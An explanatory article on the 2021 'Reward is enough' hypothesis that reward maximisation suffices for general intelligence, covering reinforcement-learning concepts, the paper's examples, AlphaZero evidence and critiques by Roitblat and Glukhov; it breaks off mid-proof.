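# "Reward Is Enough": The Claim That Maximising Reward Suffices for General Intelligence

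## Reinforcement learning and the question the 2021 paper asked

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number that the system receives as it acts. Researchers have used the approach mainly to train game-playing programs and robots, but four specialists in the field, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), made a much larger claim for it in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They also conjectured that a strong enough learner in a rich enough environment would become generally intelligent by pursuing one simple reward.

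### Agent, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal.

Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function, Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Aₜ is the action at time t and Hₜ is the history of all observations and actions up to that point. The environment is a second function, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), which gives the next observation from the history, the latest action and a source of randomness, ηₜ. Because of ηₜ, the same action in the same circumstances can have different results.

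In reinforcement learning, the agent is only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and cameras, a squirrel's legs and eyes, and other animals or people. The reward also comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. An agent that knows how the reward works can still find the task hard, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube perfectly and still fail to solve it.

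The 2021 paper also places two practical limits on the agent: it has finite machinery, such as a fixed amount of computer memory or a fixed number of neurons, and the environment does not pause while it thinks. An animal that spends too long deciding whether to run from a lion may lose the chance to escape.

The person who sets the task chooses what earns reward. Sutton and Barto mention a walking robot that earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a maze in which every step before the exit earns −1. For chess they suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. They advise using reward to specify the goal and letting the program learn how to reach it. If the program were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

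Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, in which a trainer supplies the correct answer for every example. A reward shows the agent how well it did, but not what it should have done. Sutton drew a similar contrast with heating controls in an interview about the paper, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). A controller that holds a room at a set temperature has a target and works to reduce the error to zero, he said, whereas a reward maximiser has to work out for itself what to do.

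### Return, policy and value

An action can pay off long after the agent takes it. For this reason the agent's objective is the return, the total of its rewards over time, and the immediate reward is only one part of that total. Researchers often count later rewards for less by means of a discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return is then

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward that follows directly on the present action, R₂ the one after that, and so on.

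Suppose a squirrel has found some nuts. It can eat one now for a reward of 1 and get nothing afterwards, or it can bury them and dig them up two steps later for a reward of 3. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

| Choice | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat one nut now | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bury the nuts | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 |

Burying is worth much more than eating, but this depends on the discount rate. With γ at 0.5, the store would be worth only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the squirrel would do better to eat. The two choices are worth the same when γ is about 0.58. An agent with a low discount rate is short-sighted, and at γ = 0 it considers only the next reward.

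When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. If thieves empty the store half the time, the expected return from burying falls to about 1.22, which is still more than 1. Silver and colleagues allow the return to be a plain sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum, or the average reward per step.

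A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes, or the probability that it takes each one. "Bury when there are nuts to spare, otherwise eat" is a policy. In the textbook version, the rule depends on the current state, a description of the situation that contains everything about the past that still matters for the future. Animals and robots seldom have such a complete description because much of their surroundings is out of sight. The 2021 paper therefore uses the more general form, in which the action may depend on the whole history.

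The last concept is the value function, a learned prediction of the return that will follow from a given situation if the agent keeps to its policy. One step after the squirrel buries its nuts, with no thieves about, the reward of 3 is one step closer, so the value of the situation is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The value one step earlier is the reward of 0 for burying plus 0.9 × 2.7, which again gives 2.43. In general, the value of a situation equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, averaged over the possibilities. Researchers call this the Bellman equation.

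An agent can estimate the value of a situation by recording the returns that follow it and averaging them over many visits. With the Bellman equation, it need not wait so long. A squirrel that already predicts 2.7 for having a store in the ground can judge the act of burying at once, before it has eaten anything. In this way, a rare and distant reward can guide the many small decisions that lead up to it. In the AIhub interview, Sutton described the value function of a program that learns to play the board game Go as its intuitive sense of whether it is winning, and the policy as its intuitive sense of which move to make.

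### One objective or many

AI researchers have generally divided intelligence into parts and studied them separately. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), an introduction for lay readers by one of the field's founders, lists twelve branches of the subject, including search, pattern recognition, inference, planning and learning from experience. Each area of research tended to have its own measure of success. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers framed perception as recognising and separating objects, and language as a set of tasks such as parsing sentences and detecting sentiment. They often framed social intelligence as finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

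This division of labour produced good specialised systems but left the problem of fitting them together. Some researchers had tried to assemble the parts in unified cognitive architectures, which combine separate methods for abilities such as perception, memory and movement. Silver and colleagues object that these designs lack a common objective that would explain why the parts belong together. By 2021, researchers had already unified some abilities within individual fields, training many kinds of perception on the single task of labelling examples correctly and many language skills on predicting text. That year, "Reward Is Enough" asked whether one generic objective, maximising reward, could account for all the abilities across those fields.

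"Reward Is Enough" is mainly about the problem that intelligence solves, and only secondarily about the mechanisms that solve it. When an interviewer asked Sutton why the paper had so little about how an agent builds internal models of the world, he replied: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." An agent may well need a model to earn reward, but his point was that the reward is enough to specify the problem, and the need for a model follows from it. Silver and colleagues suggest trial-and-error learning as the most general way to solve the problem, but they leave the choice of algorithm open. A lecturer at McGill University, in slides also titled *Reward is Enough*, presents the paper as a thought experiment and suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better name.

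"Reward Is Enough" adopts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, speed and good eyesight, which also help an animal get what it wants. The definition does not mention language, reasoning or resemblance to human beings. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have varying kinds and degrees of intelligence, so a squirrel is intelligent to some extent.

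McCarthy drew a different lesson from his definition. He regarded intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, only some of which researchers understood, rather than a single thing about which one could ask a yes-or-no question. He also held that nobody could yet characterise in general which computations should be called intelligent. Silver and colleagues keep his sentence about goals but try to unify intelligence under a single goal. The two views are compatible, since one objective might require many mechanisms, but McCarthy's definition does not by itself support the 2021 claim.

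The definition also doesn't specify what it takes to have a goal. In a 2020 commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton concluded that having a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who lives with a thermostat sees it as having the goal of keeping the room warm, while someone who repairs it sees a switch and some wiring. For Sutton, a goal-achieving system is one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

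### Two hypotheses about reward

The 2021 claim is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed years earlier. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *On Tasks and Rewards*, another set of slides from McGill, traces it to a 2004 text by Sutton. Under this hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as a reward, so that maximising the reward amounts to pursuing the goal.

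The reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities that arise implicitly as an agent pursues a given reward. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing it with the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that all goals of interest can be represented by rewards.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. If some human aim, such as being just to one's children, could not be expressed as a running total of reward, the reward hypothesis would be false. The squirrel's hunger could still be expressed as a number, and one could still ask whether keeping it low in a real forest takes memory and planning. If instead every aim had a matching reward, that would not tell us which abilities emerge when an agent pursues one of them, and in a bare enough environment perhaps none would. An objection to the reward hypothesis therefore does not automatically count against the reward-is-enough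 hypothesis. It does limit that hypothesis's reach, because Silver and colleagues rely on rewards to represent the many purposes that intelligence can serve, and a purpose that no reward captured would fall outside their account.

The older reward hypothesis matters for AI if one accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of achieving goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if achieving a goal also always amounts to maximising some reward, then anyone who solved reinforcement learning in general would have built AI. They prove that this condition on goals holds only for preferences that meet certain requirements.

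### The authors and the first replies

The paper also continued a line of thought from *The Bitter Lesson*. In that essay, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that use ever more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He argued that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress. The 2021 paper extends this preference for general methods to objectives, with one generic reward in place of a hand-written target for each ability.

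All four authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and had spent much of their careers on reinforcement learning. David Silver was first author of the papers on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Satinder Singh had studied how evolution might shape the rewards that animals pursue. Doina Precup also taught reinforcement learning at McGill. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, devised several of its main techniques, including temporal-difference learning, which trains a value function by comparing successive predictions. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

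The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript in November 2020 and published it online on 24 May 2021. Within about six weeks, the website TechTalks carried an essay by Herbert Roitblat, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), arguing that the claim sounded bold but was "so vague as to be almost meaningless". *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) disputed the paper's case ability by ability, from perception to imitation. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal article addressed to the paper's four authors by name, disputed that a single number could be sufficient.

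## The argument of "Reward is enough", step by step

Silver and colleagues argue for three claims of unequal strength. The interpretive claim is that one can describe intelligent behaviour as reward maximisation. The necessity claim is that whatever maximises reward in a rich environment must have the abilities that people call intelligent, because such an environment is so varied and complex that doing well in it should take many different abilities. The learning claim is that strong reinforcement-learning agents in rich environments will acquire those abilities in practice. "Reward Is Enough" states each claim in its own sentence but does not use these three names.

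| Claim | Wording | Place in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" | Formal statement of the hypothesis |
| Necessity | "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities" | Introduction, on complex environments |
| Learning | Powerful agents "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence" | Discussion of reinforcement-learning agents |

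To subserve something is to be a means to it, so the formal hypothesis claims only that an ability such as memory can be understood as a means to reward. On its own this claim is weak because, as "Reward Is Enough" concedes, a designer could bring about any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent whenever it identifies an object correctly or produces a grammatical sentence. Every behaviour would then count as reward maximisation, which leaves the hypothesis open to the charge of circularity. The paper intends a much stronger claim. It expects abilities to arise implicitly while the agent pursues some ordinary goal, such as food, whose reward is not defined in terms of them.

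A reader can accept one claim and doubt another. An economist may describe a shopper as maximising satisfaction without supposing that satisfaction explains how the shopper learned to read price labels. Similarly, keeping a kitchen clean might require planning even if no existing algorithm would learn to plan by trial and error in a kitchen. The learning claim does depend on the necessity claim, however. "Reward Is Enough" predicts that a learner will acquire an ability because its environment repeatedly requires it.

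### Hunger, cleanliness and pebbles

The article's first example is a squirrel, whose brain is the agent and whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, knowledge of what nuts are like, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to bury them, and memory to find them again. It also needs social intelligence to bluff about its stores so that other animals don't steal them.

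Each of these abilities is complicated. Handling a nut depends on the mechanics of the squirrel's muscles and bones, the size and shape of the nut, and the leaves, branches or soil around it. Wind, rain and snow change the task from day to day, and age or injury changes the squirrel's body. Maximising a simple reward can therefore require very refined skills.

The inference has the same form each time. If an agent cannot obtain the most reward in some environment without a certain ability, then an agent that does obtain the most reward there has that ability. The conclusion follows logically, so the argument depends on the premise that the ability is needed. Silver and colleagues support this premise with examples rather than proof, and they write that the squirrel "must presumably" have these abilities. The squirrel's need for memory comes from its environment, where trees are scattered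 and rivals are hungry, and not from hunger alone. With a full bowl beside its nest, it could satisfy the same reward without remembering anything.

A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness is a more striking example of an agent that needs abilities its reward does not measure. A person might supply the reward by inspecting the kitchen now and then. The robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones amid clutter and glare, even when some are damaged or caked with food, and remember where they belong. "Reward Is Enough" adds that language would let the robot predict future mess from what people are saying, and social intelligence would help it persuade young children to make less mess, so both would increase its reward.

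The most extreme example is an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. At first it needs to recognise pebbles, pick them up, store them and find its way to pebble beaches. Understanding how waves and tides distribute pebbles would help it collect more. It could then persuade people to help, use tools and vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent better technology or build a pebble-collecting corporation. The reward has no upper limit, so there is always some further method that would raise the total. "Reward Is Enough" uses the example to suggest that intelligence may emerge under very many different rewards.

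"Reward Is Enough" also applies the idea across species. Different rewards in different environments could explain why bats echolocate, whales communicate by song and chimpanzees use tools, and a single reward could explain why one animal has many abilities.

### Language as a way of getting things done

Language is a hard test for the hypothesis because by 2021 language models, which learn to predict the text in a large corpus rather than to maximise reward, had already made progress on grammar, word meaning, summarisation and dialogue. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this success but doubt that text prediction alone would produce the full range of linguistic ability.

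"Reward Is Enough" argues that learning to predict the language in a corpus may not be enough to produce the full range of human language abilities. First, people use language in the middle of other activities. Two people carrying an awkward object talk about what they can see and feel, and they gesture as they talk. Second, people speak in order to have an effect. A salesperson adjusts what they say to sell more, and a politician does so to win more votes. Third, the value of an utterance depends on the speaker's situation. A miner needs words about the stability of rock and a farmer needs words about soil, and talking takes time that the farmer could spend farming. Finally, a rich environment will produce events that no corpus covers. People facing a new disease, or a rival with a new grievance, may have to learn from experience which words are effective.

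"Reward Is Enough" treats speaking as an action and hearing as an observation. A sentence is a complex sequence of actions that an agent produces to influence other agents and so gain more reward. Understanding the warning "danger" lets the agent avoid harm, and saying "fetch" to a trained dog brings an object closer. More elaborate language also brings reward if an agent can eat only by following complicated directions to food, giving instructions for growing it or negotiating for a share. Long-term relationships may improve the agent's bargaining position.

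This explains why an agent living among speakers would gain from learning to speak, but it explains less about how language begins, since a warning has no value until somebody else understands it. The paper's examples mostly assume listeners who already respond to words.

### General intelligence in a single environment

Silver and colleagues consider general intelligence both the greatest challenge for their hypothesis and the ability for which it offers the most. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. For example, people may swim or ski to get somewhere, and write or use sign language to communicate, depending on their circumstances.

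Researchers have sometimes formalised general intelligence by scoring an agent across a large set of environments, each with its own goal. The 2021 proposal replaces the set with one complex environment and one reward. The variety of goals comes from within that environment. Over its lifetime an animal has to forage, fight and flee, and each of these subgoals serves its overall reward, such as low hunger or successful reproduction. An artificial agent that maximises its battery life or survival might likewise need to achieve a wide range of subgoals. If so, "Reward Is Enough" concludes, maximising that one reward should be enough to yield artificial general intelligence.

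The step from many goals to many subgoals limits the agent's versatility to whatever serves its own reward. The pebble collector might learn chemistry to make better quarrying tools, but it would have no reason to use that chemistry to develop a medicine for someone who asked, unless doing so helped it collect more pebbles.

Two of the four authors later acknowledged a version of this problem. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) repeat that optimising a single reward very effectively may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence. They add that pursuing a single reward does not appear to give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer towards whatever they want. To address this, they suggest a reward that adapts to the user's goals.

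### Knowledge, perception and the other abilities

Silver and colleagues treat generalisation the same way they treat general intelligence. They argue that an agent already has to generalise within one long stream of experience, even though that stream is not divided into labelled tasks. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, and may also have to cope with injury, drought or an invasive species. Researchers often define generalisation instead as transferring a solution from one problem to another, for example from photographs to paintings.

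An agent has some knowledge from the start and learns the rest. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. An early human, on the other hand, might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced locusts, war or blindness. No agent has the capacity to store the knowledge needed for every possible life, so it must learn what its own life requires. "Reward Is Enough" acknowledges that innate knowledge is an exception among the abilities it discusses, because it has to come from evolution or a designer rather than from the agent's experience.

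"Reward is enough" compares reward with supervised learning as a basis for perception. Labels treat all mistakes of a given type alike, whereas the harm from mistaking a crocodile for something else depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming. Perception also involves action. A person identifies the contents of a pocket by moving their fingertips, and an animal spends time and energy when it turns its head to check for predators. A reward-maximising agent would have to take the harm, time and energy into account.

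Other agents are part of the environment, so earning reward includes dealing with them well. An equilibrium strategy can protect a player against the worst its opponents might do, but a reward maximiser can do better against opponents who make mistakes by exploiting those mistakes. If other agents adapt to its behaviour, it may need to bluff, hide information or randomise its actions so that they cannot exploit it.

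Imitation in AI usually means copying a teacher's recorded actions. A baby watching its mother has no such record. It has to relate her body to its own, and it may do better to copy her choice of food than her muscle movements. People can also learn without a teacher, as when someone sees a fallen log across a stream and gets the idea of a bridge. "Reward Is Enough" offers this last account as speculation. Each account in this group outlines how an ability could serve reward, but none includes an experiment in which the ability emerged.

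### What AlphaZero learned

The evidence from working systems comes mainly from board games. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory. Researchers used to study openings, local shapes, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had great difficulty combining the results.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the program AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned by playing against itself, with no examples of human play. Its only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It played 4.9 million games in about three days.

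After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and "life and death" (whether a group of stones can survive). By 70 hours it could manage several battles at once. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. After 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

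"Reward Is Enough" (2021) attributes these results to AlphaZero, but the paper it cites is about AlphaGo Zero, the less general program that came before. Some of the Go skills it lists also came from older programs. For the understanding of how local battles interact, it cites a book on AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, identify the version that beat him as AlphaGo Master, which had used human games. DeepMind (2017) had also reported that an earlier AlphaGo invaded the corner early at the "3-3 point", a surprising opening move that textbooks discouraged. This loose attribution barely weakens the argument, because AlphaGo Zero also played 3-3 invasions and learned most of the same skills without human games.

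One of the listed skills, playing safe when ahead, shows how a reward can explain an ability. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that a program rewarded only for winning or losing has no explicit incentive to win by more points. Suppose one move leads to a win by 20 points with probability 0.8, and another to a win by half a point with probability 0.95. The expected rewards are

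bold move: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

safe move: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

The program should prefer the safe move, even though it gives up almost the whole margin. Nobody needs to write a rule about caution.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go, with a reward of 0 for a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, found that during training it discovered all twelve of the openings that people played most often in an online database. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported that the program also discovered familiar ideas such as king safety and pawn structure, and that it would sacrifice pieces early in a game for an advantage that appeared only much later.

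Observers might be reading human ideas into a machine's moves. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked this by examining AlphaZero's neural network at many points in training. They fitted simple statistical models to predict human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. Many concepts were easier to predict from this activity than from the raw board position, so the network was computing something related to them. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, the total value of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way. However, the method detects only correlations, so it cannot prove that the network uses a concept to choose its moves.

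*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features that do not appear in human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network and worked with four of the world's top grandmasters to test whether people could understand and apply them.

These results support the necessity and learning claims within a board game. A program with one sparse reward became very strong and developed a variety of skills in the process. However, it started with the rules of the game and a search procedure. The researchers also trained a separate copy for each game, so no single agent acquired the skills of all three. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment. They mention programs that learned to play Atari video games and robots that learned to grasp objects, and say that all of these environments are far narrower than the ones animals face. In 2025,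 Silver and Sutton wrote that agents of this type had not moved from simulated problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world.

### The case against separate and rival objectives

Silver and colleagues claim that a single objective has several advantages over many. It explains why an ability exists. A system trained to tell crocodiles from logs shows what the ability does, but an agent trying not to be eaten also has a reason to tell them apart. A common goal also determines how abilities should fit together. In Go, a player must weigh a local gain against influence over the rest of the board, and the chance of winning gives a common measure for both. Finally, a common goal can cover behaviour that is hard to define as a separate task, such as pacifying an angry aggressor or taking a sharp object out of a pocket.

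A sceptic could accept these advantages and still propose a different common goal. The authors consider several.

Prediction and the search for patterns in data can help an agent understand its experience, but they provide no principle for choosing actions. A perfect forecast of rain does not determine whether to go out. "Reward Is Enough" concludes that these methods cannot be enough on their own for goal-oriented intelligence. This follows quite directly from McCarthy's definition, which makes achieving goals the essence of intelligence. It would be less convincing to someone who thinks that understanding the world is already a form of intelligence.

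Supervised learning from human examples does produce actions, and "Reward Is Enough" allows that all human abilities might conceivably emerge from enough human data. But it argues that a system trained this way would struggle with non-human goals in non-human environments, and may not find solutions that people have never shown it. The Go experiments offer some support for this. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of expert human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, was beating it within 24 hours of training. By 2025, after the rise of large language models, Silver and Sutton granted that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level. They still thought it unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across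 many important subjects.

"Reward is enough" raises a similar objection to offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Even a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its beliefs, correct the errors that matter most to its present problem and try things that are not in the recordings.

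"Reward Is Enough" treats evolution as a special case of its hypothesis, in which natural selection maximises one possible reward, reproductive success, through mutation and the mixing of genes. Designers of artificial agents can choose other rewards and other methods. Evolution may also account for only part of natural intelligence. It supplies the brain of a human baby, and trial-and-error learning within a lifetime may then develop an adult's abilities.

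Another proposal, from neuroscience, is that brains work to minimise surprise, or a related quantity called free energy. "Reward Is Enough" accepts that this may yield several abilities, but objects that nobody can direct such a system towards a wide range of goals. It might therefore lack skills that a particular goal requires, such as the tactics needed to checkmate an opponent. The paper also finds mathematical optimisation too general, because one can maximise any quantity and the mathematics does not describe an agent whose actions change what it observes next, in a world that keeps changing while it decides.

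### What the authors do not promise

The hypothesis leaves the agent's design open, so Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in gathering reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

"Reward is enough" offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, which is the amount of experience an agent needs before it performs well. How quickly abilities emerge, and how far they develop, will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. The paper also accepts that learning can fail in some constructed environments. Consider a lock with a ten-digit code that gives a reward for the right code and no hint after a wrong one. An agent would need about five billion attempts on average, and each failure would rule out only one code. The paper therefore limits its claim about learning to natural or similarly complex environments,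 where it expects partial successes to give the agent useful information.

"Reward Is Enough" responds to the worry that a single number carries too little information to learn from. It argues that an agent can also use everything else it observes. The agent can learn a value function, build a model that predicts its next observations, or watch other agents. The paper leaves open which of these methods to use and how to combine them. It acknowledges that many researchers work on simplified problems because learning efficiently is difficult, but it favours tackling the general problem directly.

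Sutton's remark to AIhub in October 2021, that reward is enough for the problem and not for the solution, fits these reservations. In the same interview he referred to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between what a system computes and why, the algorithms and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. Sutton placed reinforcement learning mainly at the first level. He thought AI researchers had neglected that level while they argued about whether to use neural networks or symbolic rules, which is a second-level question. On this reading, the interpretive and necessity claims concern the problem an intelligent agent faces. The learning claim is also a prediction that reward-driven learners will solve that problem, and whether they do depends on algorithms the article does not specify.

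## Is the claim circular or impossible to test?

Some of the earliest objections to the 2021 claim were about its logic. If intelligence means success in earning reward, then maximising reward produces intelligence by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. And if every behaviour maximises some reward, the claim fits whatever an animal or a machine does. Both objections hold against a loose reading of the claim. Whether they also hold against a stricter reading depends largely on whether researchers must specify the reward before they see the behaviour.

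### Defining intelligence by reward

In his TechTalks essay, Herbert Roitblat reduced the argument to three propositions, taking each from the authors' own wording:

1. Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
2. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
3. Maximising reward is the measure of success.

If achieving goals is the same as maximising reward, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then the argument amounts to the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compared it to a scene in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a candidate doctor explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property. This only renames the effect. He also compared it to saying that accumulating a lot of money is enough to become wealthy, which is true if being wealthy means having accumulated a lot of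 money, but does not explain how anyone does it.

Sutton accepted part of this. In the AIhub interview, the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked him whether the paper meant that an agent maximising reward in some general setting would become generally intelligent. Sutton answered that anyone with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent, "almost by definition". This follows from McCarthy's definition of intelligence if goals are expressed as rewards.

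Roitblat's argument that the claim is circular has a gap, however, because his substitution works only if "intelligence" and "abilities" mean the same thing. The sentence he quoted for his first proposition is about "most if not all abilities that are studied in natural and artificial intelligence". Researchers can recognise these abilities without knowing anything about reward. For example, they can test whether a squirrel remembers where it buried a nut, or whether a robot can tell a clean fork from a dirty one. The statement that a hungry squirrel needs memory is therefore not true by definition, and it would be false if the squirrel had a full bowl of food beside its nest.

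The claim comes closest to being circular for general intelligence, because "Reward Is Enough" defines that ability in terms of goals. But one can still doubt whether a single reward in a single complex environment gives rise to a wide variety of subgoals.

Chemists explained opium's effect better once they isolated morphine, which they could identify without watching anyone fall asleep. A reward can explain behaviour in the same way if someone can identify it independently of that behaviour. The reward in Go meets this condition, because the programmers fixed it before the program played its first game. The rewards of animals and people are much harder to identify.

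### Rewards inferred after the fact

The psychologist B. F. Skinner was a behaviourist who explained behaviour by a history of stimuli and rewards rather than by thoughts. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he extended this approach to language, and in 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky published a famous attack on the book. Roitblat retells one of Chomsky's examples, in which someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch". On Skinner's analysis, some feature of the painting must have prompted the word because saying it in the presence of that feature had been rewarded before. But the person might equally have said "crooked", "hideous" or "let's get some lunch". Skinner could not identify the feature or show that the reward had occurred, so he could only assume both after hearing the remark.

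Roitblat thinks the 2021 argument has the same fault. He counts it as at least the third serious attempt to explain all learning by one generic mechanism, after Skinner's and a 1986 neural network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. In his view, all three projects reported results that fitted their theory and neglected other explanations. He writes that rewards of this kind are good for explaining an action after it has happened but do not help anyone outside the laboratory predict the next one.

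Silver and colleagues address the comparison with behaviourism in one sentence. They acknowledge that behaviourists already treated language as reward maximisation, but reply that reinforcement learning differs because the agent can build and use an internal state. Sutton gave Hanson a similar answer. He understood behaviourists to have forbidden talk about what goes on inside the mind, whereas he said AI is all about what goes on inside. He admitted that he had not studied the controversy carefully.

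This reply deals with the ban on inner states, but not with the problem raised by Chomsky's painting. Even if an agent has an elaborate internal state, observers may still be guessing its reward from its behaviour. Hanson had raised the difficulty with a child who says "we go to the store", hears her mother correct it to "we went", and keeps saying "go". It is not obvious what reward would explain this. Near the end of the AIhub interview, Sutton conceded that "we don't know what our rewards are", and suggested that people probably value understanding the world for its own sake. Nobody has yet specified the human reward in advance, so the complaint still applies to people.

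Glukhov went further and called the 2021 hypothesis a reincarnation of radical behaviourism. He matched the two vocabularies term by term:

| Behaviourism | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | State |
| Response | Action |
| Reinforcement and punishment | Positive and negative reward |
| Operant conditioning | Improving the policy |

He also rejected the reply about internal states. He pointed out that even Skinner allowed that organisms have them, but regarded what people notice by introspection as a by-product of their genetic and environmental history. The hypothesis does resemble Skinner's theory, but this does not by itself count against it, since a theory can resemble a failed one and still be right. The two also explain behaviour differently. Reinforcement learning researchers explain an agent's choices by its value function and its model of the world, and they can make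 predictions about these internal parts.

Glukhov challenges the claim further with examples from economics. He argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial reward because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. A defender can add "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to the innovator's reward, but once the reward includes everything that might move a person, we can no longer identify what entrepreneurs are maximising. He makes a similar point about criminals, many of whom earn less over a lifetime than they would in lawful work. He thinks this refutes the single-reward principle, but it shows only that criminals are not successfully maximising lifetime income. They may be maximising something else, or trying to maximise income and doing it badly. The example does show the choice a defender faces, which is to name a specific reward that may turn out to be wrong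 or to leave the reward unnamed and make the claim impossible to disprove.

Glukhov applies the same argument to language. Monkeys that give false alarm calls can steal food, so their reward is easy to identify, but the rewards for literature and philosophy are less obvious. If literature is rewarded for binding society together, and philosophy for defining what is good, then each activity has its own reward, and the theory has returned to the separate objectives it was meant to replace. His argument about perception is weaker. Better eyesight would help a web-building spider but would also use energy, and Glukhov thinks someone must construct a special formula to weigh the two. But if the spider's reward is satiation, the energy its eyes use will make it hungrier, so the reward already accounts for that energy.

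The evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a related complaint in 1979 about explanations that treat every feature of an organism as an adaptation. Their example was the richly decorated spandrels of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where two arches meet. It would be a mistake to explain the spandrels as made for the decoration, because building with arches always produces them and the artists decorated spaces that were already there. Roitblat also cites their discussion of Aztec human sacrifice. Some scholars had explained it as a remedy for a shortage of meat, although other protein was readily available and only privileged people, who already had enough to eat, ate the victims.

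An ability could be a spandrel too. Suppose a kitchen robot develops sharp eyesight to find dirty forks, and as a result can also tell one child's face from another. Recognising faces might not help it keep the kitchen clean. Such an ability would be an exception to the formal hypothesis, which covers intelligence and its associated abilities in general. Unlike the charge of circularity, this possibility can be tested by disabling the robot's ability to recognise faces and seeing whether the kitchen gets any dirtier.

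### Why every behaviour maximises some reward

The suspicion that one can always find a suitable reward has a simple proof. In the formalism of the 2021 paper, the reward comes from the environment and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Take any policy α, however foolish, and define the reward as

Rₜ₊₁ = 1 if Aₜ = α(Hₜ), and 0 otherwise.

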